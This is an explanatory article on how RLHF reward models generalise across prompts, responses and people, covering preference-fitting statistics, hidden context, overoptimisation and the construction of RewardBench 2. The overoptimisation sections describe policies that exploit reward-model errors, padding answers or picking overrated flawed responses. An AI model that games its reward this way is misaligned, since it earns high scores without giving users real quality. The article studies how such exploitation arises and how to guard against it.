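# How well reward models generalise in RLHF: human values, correctness, safety and robustness to bias

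## Reward models and the kinds of generalisation they need

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score or verdict on the response's quality. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF suits goals that people can't write down as a formula, such as giving a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, because people can usually still say which of two responses they prefer.

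A reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons between responses. It is then used to score new responses, to prompts that may look nothing like those in its training data, on behalf of people who may not share the annotators' preferences. It generalises well if its scores are still right in these conditions. Errors also do more damage than they would in most classifiers, because the language model is trained to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model overrates flattery, the language model learns to flatter more.

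### The RLHF pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard pipeline. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and samples two or more responses to each of many prompts. Annotators (people or AI systems) mark which response they prefer. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair, and the developer fits a reward model to these pairs. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model, now called the policy. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

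InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT inherited, used roughly 10,000 example answers for the instruction-following stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The policy does not chase the score freely. Training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the literature calls the reference:

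average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The developer sets β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

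Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how strongly the policy depends on the score. If two responses' scores differ by 0.8 and β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^0.8, or about 2.2. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^8, close to 3,000. The factor is the same whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or a mistake, so with a weak penalty, a small scoring error can come to dominate the policy's behaviour. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall.

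### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons say which of two responses is better, and the training algorithm needs a number for each. Most reward models bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

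Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. Response A gives a definition and an example, and the reward model scores it 1.2. Response B gives only the definition and scores 0.4. The formula converts the difference of 0.8 into a 69% chance that an annotator prefers A.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the probabilities agree with the annotators' choices as well as they can. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

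loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and the update moves the two scores closer together. B's score eventually overtakes A's if further comparisons also favour responses like B.

Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4, but leaves the difference at 0.8, the probability at 69% and the loss unchanged. Zhao proves more generally that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 6.2 on one prompt therefore doesn't indicate a better answer than a score of 1.2 on another, and the data don't determine whether a response is good in absolute terms. This is why evaluators rely on pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher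 score.

A more serious gap is that the data does not record why an annotator prefers one answer to another. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The annotator chooses the one that is more cautious and admits uncertainty over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the annotator valued caution or brevity, or how they would judge two longer answers. Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons equally well but disagree on others. How the reward model generalises depends on which rule it learns, and measuring accuracy on more pairs of the same kind may not distinguish between them.

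### Scalar, implicit and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, the base model, by adding a small layer that maps the internal representation of the response's last token to a score. They then train the whole model with the loss above.

An implicit reward model comes out of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy straight on preference pairs. The trick is to read Zhao's formula for the optimal policy backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal

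β × log( policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) )

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels whenever one compares two responses to the same prompt, so the DPO loss can put this expression where Bradley–Terry has a score. Any policy trained this way can then serve as a judge. It scores a response by how much more probable training has made it.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) points out that scalar (or explicit) and implicit reward models can share their data, loss and base model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that the implicit type generalises less well. They trained both types on one preference dataset at a time, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs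 from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The scalar model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the familiar data and in more than 90% of those on the unfamiliar data. The implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. This drop is modest, and the tests covered only fairly small models on English chat, instruction-following and summarisation. Still, the results clearly show that two reward models can be about equally accurate on data like their own but differ on other data.

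A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses and writes a verdict or grade, often after reasoning about the responses. *RRC* (2026) treats generative and scalar reward models as the two mainstream designs. A variant between the two asks a language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Because a generative judge's instructions are ordinary text, a developer can change its criteria without retraining it, though its verdicts may not follow the new criteria.

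Any of these reward models can also steer a language model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, a program samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. This differs from ordering a typical pair of responses because, as N grows, the highest-scoring response is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates, if the sample contains any.

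Developers do not need a learned reward model for tasks where a program can check the answer. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and checks a few known values. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it produced the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. But such programs cannot check whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, or whether a reply to a grieving user is kind. Developers therefore combine the two methods, as in the last stage of DeepSeek R1's published recipe, which uses verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

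### Four shifts between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the prompts, responses or people in the training data and those met in use. A reward model in RLHF can meet four of them, often at once:

- New prompts: a developer trains the reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and then uses it on summaries of news articles.
- New responses: halfway through training, the policy starts to answer in long bulleted lists that the starting model hardly ever wrote.
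- New preference attributes: the annotators rewarded thorough answers, and now a user wants a terse one.
- New people: the annotators liked a formal tone, and the user likes a casual one.

A preference attribute is any property of a response that can make someone prefer it, such as accuracy, brevity, formality or harmlessness.

Researchers have been separating prompt shift from response shift for some years. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured accuracy and calibration when the prompts, the responses or both differed from the training data, including when they were in other languages. Lin and colleagues tested each shift separately. To test prompt shift, they used the Reddit-to-news case, with the same annotators labelling both sets. To test response shift, they kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones from a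 different language model, both before and after that model's preference training. The implicit reward model did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show why the combination is worse than either shift alone. They compare the policy's average reward under the learned reward model with its average under the true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the two is at most

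C_prompt × C_policy × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution)

Each C is a coverage factor that equals 1 when use matches training exactly and grows as use concentrates on things that were rare in training. As a hypothetical example, if coding questions make up 10% of the prompts in the preference data and 90% of those in reinforcement learning, with everything else unchanged, C_prompt is about 2.8. If the starting model answers in bullet points 1% of the time on every prompt, and the trained policy does so 50% of the time, C_policy is about 5. Their product is roughly 14, so if a reward model has a typical error of 0.05 on its training distribution, its estimate of the policy's average reward could be off by as much as 0.7.

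That figure is an upper limit, and real errors may be much smaller. The bound also depends on a quantity that nobody can observe directly, since pairwise labels do not reveal the true reward. It does not hold if the policy writes things that the starting model never would. Still, its structure shows that the KL penalty acts only on C_policy, so the penalty gives no protection to a developer who trains on an unfamiliar mix of prompts.

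More comparisons would not necessarily help with the response shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data if all the data come from the starting model. A reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly can only approximate it, and the best approximation for the early responses is generally not the best one for the later responses. Data about the responses that the policy writes now would help.

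When prompts or responses are new, we can at least assume that a fixed right answer exists and the reward model fails to identify it. That assumption is harder to maintain when the attributes are new. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies responses along five dimensions: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. One test item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". A terse, highly formal response suits a user who wants a precise legal definition, while a chatty, wordy one suits a user preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Both responses can be accurate and harmless, so a general measure of quality cannot separate them. Strictly speaking, this is a prompt shift because the request states the preference, but the correct ranking of the same two responses reverses between requests. A reward model that always favours detail will therefore rank the responses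 incorrectly for one of the requests, however well it detects detail.

When a reward model must generalise to new people, there is no longer one right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which user A prefers the formal response to a prompt and user B the casual one. A reward model shared between them scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user. If instead 70% of annotators prefer the formal response, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. Under the optimal-policy formula with β at 0.1, that gap raises the odds of the formal response about 4,800-fold. The policy then almost always chooses the formal response over the casual one, even though the reward model fits the annotators' 70/30 split without error.

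Personalised reward models try to avoid this by making the score depend on the user. But they have to generalise to each new user from only a handful of comparisons, as *PerSPL* (2026) notes. A person's preferences also change with the situation. *P-GenRM* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants brevity while driving and expressiveness in casual settings. Using a larger model does not necessarily help. In tests of user-specific preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a 20-billion-parameter reward model 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family in all three subject areas.

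### Human values, correctness, safety and robustness to bias

What should survive these shifts? Developers want at least four properties from a reward model, and the word "quality" hides the differences between them.

Correctness means that the reward model scores true statements above false ones, right solutions above wrong ones, and responses that follow instructions faithfully above those that don't. It is the easiest of the four to test, because testers can often determine the right answer without asking people which response they prefer.

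Safety means that a reward model ranks responses to risky requests correctly. It should score a refusal above a helpful answer when the user wants to do harm, and a helpful answer above a refusal when the request only sounds alarming. A reward model that always favours refusals would fail in the second case.

A reward model is robust to bias if its score does not change with features that are irrelevant to quality in the case at hand. The most common such feature is length. Zhao describes how annotators may often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model can then learn to use length itself to predict preference, and the policy can raise its score by padding its answers. A feature that correlates with preference in the training data but is not the reason for it is called a shortcut.

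Capturing human values is the hardest kind of generalisation to define. A workable definition is that the reward model's rankings agree with the considered judgements of the people it is meant to serve, including on questions where those people disagree with one another. The definition leaves open who those people are because preference data cannot settle that. Zhao writes that a reward is "a scalar modeling device" and not the same thing as human values.

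A reward model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.8% on safety but 37.2% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The ranking of models also changed with the subject. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a generative judge, beat the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics by 89.8% to 77.6% but lost to it on safety by 88.1% to 96.7%. This is presumably partly because the tasks call for different abilities. Recognising a refusal often takes only its opening words, but finding a mistake in a calculus problem requires following the calculation.

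Correctness and safety can also conflict. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are correct but unsafe, and a reward model needs to rank them below a refusal.

High accuracy can hide a failure. If the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of a test's pairs, a reward model that only counts words will score 80% without measuring correctness. Testing it on pairs of equal length would reveal the problem. Accuracy can also hide a failure to represent some people's values. If a tenth of raters consistently want the opposite of what the rest want, a reward model that always predicts the majority's preference is 90% accurate on the pooled labels but wrong about that tenth every time.

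## When preference data can teach a reward that carries over

A simple model of preference shows when comparisons leave many scoring rules open and when they narrow them down to one.

### Reward as a weighted sum of attributes

Suppose that a person's true reward for a response is a weighted sum of its attributes:

r(x, y) = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …

Each a is the amount of one attribute that response y has as an answer to prompt x, and each w is the value of one unit of that attribute. The weights can depend on the person and on the prompt, since brevity matters more in a summary than in a short story. Real preferences may not be a simple weighted sum, but this one is enough to show where the difficulties come from.

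The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …)))

Here each d is the amount of an attribute in response A minus the amount in response B. If two responses are equally formal, comparing them gives no direct information about the weight on formality.

Now take two attributes, correctness and length, each either 1 or 0. In every training pair, one response is long and correct and the other is short and wrong. Annotators choose the long, correct one 80% of the time. Both differences equal 1, so the predicted probability depends only on the sum of the two weights. The fit is best when the sum is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and it makes no difference how the sum is divided:

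| Weights on (correctness, length) | Long correct preferred to short wrong | Short correct preferred to long wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 0) | 80% | 80% |
| (0.69, 0.69) | 80% | 50% |
| (0, 1.39) | 80% | 20% |

The first column of predictions is for pairs like those in the training data, and the second is for a kind of pair the data lack. All three reward models have the same average training loss, about 0.50, and neither a million more training pairs of the same kind nor a held-out test made of such pairs would distinguish them. Even weights of (2.39, −1), which penalise length, fit equally well, and they predict 97% on the new pairs.

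Training still settles on one division of the weight between correctness and length. If the reward model is linear in the two attributes and both weights start at zero, gradient descent moves them by equal amounts and stops with both at 0.69. But a reward model reads attributes from the internal features of its base model, and some are easier to read than others. If the length feature is three times as large as the correctness feature, gradient descent stops at effective weights of about 0.14 for correctness and 1.25 for length. The short correct answer then has only a 25% chance of beating the long wrong one. When the data don't determine the weights, they depend partly on the base model's features, which may not favour correctness.

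### Overlap between attributes

Having annotators also compare two correct responses, one long and one short, removes the ambiguity. If they choose each half the time, the weight on length is 0 and the weight on correctness is the full 1.39. If they choose the long one two thirds of the time, the weight on length is 0.69.

The attributes must appear in enough different combinations for their effects to be estimated separately. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. The number of informative pairs matters more than the size of the dataset. With 100 pairs of equally correct responses, the standard error of the length weight is about 0.2, whether the dataset has a thousand other pairs or a million.

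Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a general version in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, that the features and weights are bounded, and that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With d features and n comparisons, the error then shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n. However, they measure error as, in effect, the typical mistake in score differences on the training pairs, which is zero for all three sets of weights in the worked example. The guarantee extends to a new pair only if its feature differences resemble some combination of those in the data.

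The assumption of fixed features fails for most real reward models, because developers usually train the whole network and not just the final weights. For rewards that are not linear in fixed features, Zhu and colleagues obtain a weaker bound, which includes a term that does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, arrive at overlap from causal inference, the branch of statistics that asks what would have happened under a different treatment. They treat a prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. To generalise, a reward model must predict the outcome of treatments that no annotator received. They show that the data determine those outcomes under four assumptions:

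- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that this annotator makes when shown this pair.
- Unconfoundedness: whatever determines which annotators see which pairs does not also affect their preferences.
- Latent sufficiency: a set of underlying attributes captures everything in the text that affects the reward.
- Latent positivity: every combination of those attributes has some chance of appearing in the data.

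One can then predict the choice on an unseen pair by averaging the choices on seen pairs with the same attributes, even if the attributes don't combine as a weighted sum. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several settings can sometimes make up for the failure of one.

Latent positivity is hard to satisfy with ordinary text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely succinct and that questions about work tend to get formal answers. To test how much such correlations matter, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs. They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on subsets in which the two attributes were correlated to different degrees.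 One test set kept the training correlation, and in another the two attributes were negatively correlated.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changes, while accuracy on the reversed data falls by almost seven points. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a developer who used the dataset unchanged would be near the third row. Correlation doesn't explain all of the error, because accuracy is below 70% even in the best case, probably because the reward models estimate the two attributes imperfectly from the text. The experiment also made the problem easier than usual, since one fixed formula produced every label.

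### Weights that change with the prompt or the person

Overlap identifies the weights behind the choices in the data, but those weights may not hold elsewhere. Suppose annotators compare only chat responses and give length a weight of 0.69. The same people would give it a weight of −0.69 in summaries. A reward model trained on the chat data can learn the chat weight perfectly. For two equally correct summaries, it predicts that people will choose the longer one 67% of the time, but they choose it 33% of the time. More chat comparisons would only make the estimate of the chat weight more precise. The model also needs comparisons of summaries, and it has to distinguish summaries from chat responses.

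If a weight depends on the person, the model may have nothing to recognise. The problem gets worse when people write their own prompts, as they do when a chatbot asks its users which of two answers they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. Less expert users ask other questions. A reward model trained on everyone's choices could learn that niche medical questions deserve jargon, and then favour a jargon-filled answer even when a worried patient asks one. Expertise is a confounder because it affects both the prompt and the preference.

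To study this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with two parts. In one, annotators judged which response was more helpful, mostly on ordinary requests. In the other, they judged which was less harmful, mostly on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers gave each reward model the objective that applied and tested its predictions of choices where the objective and the type of prompt did not match. For example, a model had to predict which response to a provocation someone who cared only about helpfulness would choose.

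They compared three designs. The simplest added the objective to the model's input. The second computed a shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective. The third also added a penalty when another network could predict the objective from that representation. When the objective always matched the prompt type in training, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy rose in every design as they mixed mismatched examples into the training data. Separate outputs improved accuracy, and the penalty improved it further.

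Besides knowing the objective, the models therefore needed to see each objective applied to both types of prompt. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) supplied the labels for mismatched cases, which GPT-3.5 had produced. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators only 63% of the time when judging by the same objective, so part of the failure on mismatched cases may come from the change of labeller. Still, the gains from mixing in mismatched examples are what we would expect if a lack of overlap contributed to the failure.

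### Attributes that the model cannot represent

Varied data and stable weights do not help with an attribute that the reward model cannot detect. Suppose people care only about correctness, with a weight of 1.39, which means they choose the correct response 80% of the time. The model can measure only length. If the longer response is correct in 80% of pairs and the shorter one in the other 20%, people choose the longer response 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of the time. The model fits this with a length weight of about 0.75, although the true weight is zero. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The data include pairs in which the shorter response is correct, which would separate the two attributes, but the model cannot distinguish these pairs from the rest.

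One remedy is to give the reward model explicit measurements. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four to the text: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. Ten language models trained on HH-RLHF without these features scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the features, the best model reached 0.84. This sizeable gain in predicting the dataset's labels does not show that the model gives each feature the right weight. Adding length as an input makes its effect easier to inspect, but also makes length easier to exploit as a shortcut.

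Some attributes never vary in the training data. If no response cites an invented source, the two responses in every pair are the same on that attribute, so any weight the reward model gives it fits the data equally well. The base model may have learned to recognise invented sources from its earlier training, but the comparisons do not show whether citing them is good or bad. That information has to come from another source, such as new comparisons, or a written criterion or a few examples supplied when the model judges responses.

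### Hidden context and the Borda count

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators without identifying each comparison's annotator in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from that input, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and passing lapses of judgement.

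They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. For a minority, the grant is the most useful thing the chatbot could mention. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from an answer that covers the grant, and 20% gain 20 units. Covering it is worth 3.2 units per user on average. But if the only alternative is an answer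 that omits the grant, that answer wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores it 1.39 higher, and would do so whether the minority gained 2 units or 2,000.

With more alternatives, the reward model can score the minority's choice higher. Suppose the dataset contains ten answers. The 80% rank the grant answer one place below a rival, while the 20% rank the grant answer first and that rival last, nine places apart. On average the grant answer is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 place higher, so the reward model scores it above the rival, even though 80% of users would choose the rival. The Borda count reflects the strength of a preference only through the number of other responses ranked between the two.

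That isn't a reliable guide to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses and these values:

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Sixty per cent of people prefer A to B, and A's average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for B. Yet the reward model ranks B higher because B's Borda count is 0.60 and A's is 0.57. B's count is higher because B beats C so often. If the dataset contained only A and B, the reward model would rank A higher. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer collected.

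The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. In practice, comparisons are limited and concentrate on responses that particular language models tend to write, and a neural network cannot score each response independently of the others. In the three-response case, enough extra comparisons between A and B would return A to first place. So the theorem shows what kind of average the model is learning, but it does not reliably predict the ranking a model will learn from a real dataset.

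Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response. Disagreement about the Pell Grant is different because it is concentrated on one topic and follows income.

No method can always recover a response's average value from anonymous comparisons. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people choose A and half choose B. An algorithm given only these choices must return the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one.

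Distributional preference learning can detect hidden context without recording it. The reward model outputs a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, and the training loss favours a wide spread where annotators' choices conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B, after relabelling half the data so that a prompt no longer revealed which objective the annotator had used. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

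A standard reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both. One version of the distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when responses were compared by their average scores. The rate fell to 13.4% when they were compared by a score near the bottom of each response's range, which penalises responses that do well on one objective and badly on the other. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the standard model's. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores, so the results show how the models compare given pairs of responses, not how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

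With the original labels, the reward models could predict the objective from the prompt, so the context was not fully hidden. But the same kind of correlation between prompt and objective left Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models near chance on mismatched cases. Randomising the objective breaks this correlation, but the developer must then record the objective for each label, or the model will average over the objectives.

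### Why a small average error can do large harm

Even if the data are good enough for the reward model to be almost always right, a policy that searches for high scores can still end up with bad responses, because the search favours responses that the model overrates.

Imagine a language model whose ordinary responses have a true quality spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The reward model scores these exactly. But one response in a thousand has a serious hidden flaw, so its true quality is 0, and the reward model gives it 1. On random pairs of responses, this reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 99.8%, and its mean squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-N selection then gives these averages:

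| N | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

At first the search mostly finds better ordinary responses. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, and the reward model always picks a flawed response when there is one. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Under the optimal-policy formula, flawed responses make up 11% of the policy's output when β is 0.1 and 92% when it is 0.05.

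Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad this can get. They assume that true and predicted rewards lie in a fixed range, and they measure the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's own responses. They define regret as the gap in true reward between the chosen responses and those of a good comparison policy. For best-of-N, the regret can grow as

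√(N × mean squared error)

up to logarithmic factors. For any method of selection, however sophisticated, there are cases in which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

C measures how far the comparison policy departs from the starting model. It is the average ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the starting model, taken over the comparison policy's responses. If C is 400 and the mean squared error is 0.001, the regret can be at least 0.16, about five times the typical error of 0.03.

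These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage, so a real reward model with the same average error may do much better. As with the bound from Tang and colleagues, developers can't measure the error directly. But the pattern does occur in practice. When Huang and colleagues used an open reward model to choose among N answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

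Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can count. It raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas the KL penalty allows an exponential increase. In the example above, with β at 0.1, flawed responses would make up about 0.6% of the output instead of 11%, and average true quality would be 0.53 instead of 0.47. With the right β, the method achieves the best possible regret up to a constant factor, and drawing more samples does not undo this guarantee. Choosing that β requires knowing C and the reward model's error, which developers generally don't know.

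Rare comparisons can cause as much trouble as rare responses. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four possible responses. As an illustration, suppose that citing an invented source lowers the true reward by 1 and a courteous tone raises it by 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between two responses that cite invented sources and differ only in tone. The other compares a response that cites an invented source with one that doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator has a 27% chance of picking the wrong response in that comparison. If that happens, the reward model learns that invented sources are good, and a policy that maximises its score will use them. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons of tone the developer adds.

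This construction is artificial, since the dataset grows without ever gaining a second informative comparison. If such comparisons made up even 1% of the data, collecting more data would eventually correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues also show that a pessimistic policy, which maximises the lowest reward plausible given the data, avoids this mistake. It discounts responses whose estimated value depends on only one or two comparisons, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

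*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds pessimism into the reward model and proves that the resulting policy is good if the data cover a good policy well. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the class of reward models includes the true one. Developers cannot verify the second assumption for human preferences. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) finds that a policy can learn at the same rate without pessimism and with much less computation, but the paper's analysis of fixed datasets still relies on a measure of coverage.

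Coverage is the condition that language data are least likely to meet. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the policy used to collect the data often covers the desired policy poorly because there are so many possible responses. Pessimism then keeps the trained policy near familiar responses. This guards against flawed responses that the reward model overrates, but it also keeps the policy from good responses unlike any that annotators have compared.

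## Testing for correctness and safety across real-world tasks

Testers collect responses whose correct ranking they already know and count how often the reward model reproduces it, because nobody can measure the model's error against the true reward. What a good test result means depends on how they find prompts, get responses, decide which responses are right and turn the reward model's scores into that result.

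The first widely used benchmark of this kind was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. It covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item is a preference pair, so the score is pairwise accuracy. The *RewardBench* paper describes items in which one response is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

Reward models soon scored close to the maximum on RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B reached 95.0, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Some of this progress may have come from training data that overlapped with the test. For example, the developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 training pairs from a later version because the pairs overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

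### How RewardBench 2 is built

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations recorded with users' consent. The team sorted the prompts by subject, checked them for overlap with twenty common language-model tests, and kept 1,865 of about 3,000 candidates.

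Twenty language models wrote most of the responses. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model or related models, so if one family had written most of the right responses, reward models built on that family would have had an unfair advantage.

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Basis of the label |
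|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Agreement between two AI judges |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint | A program that checks the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the correct answer | A majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that it should not fulfil | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check |
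| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | The way the team generated the responses |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers | A manual check |

For the factuality items, the team collected ordinary responses and told language models to include subtle errors in others. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the facts that are hardest to judge. Reward models found ordinary mistakes harder to spot than deliberate ones.

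The precise-instruction items add a constraint to a user's prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a reward model might have to choose between a poor answer that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that ignores it, and it is unclear which should score higher.

The wrong responses for the focus items come from a language model that slightly rewrites the prompt and answers the new version. For example, one user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one wrong response covers the bombings' environmental effects. The team checked that this method worked but did not check every item.

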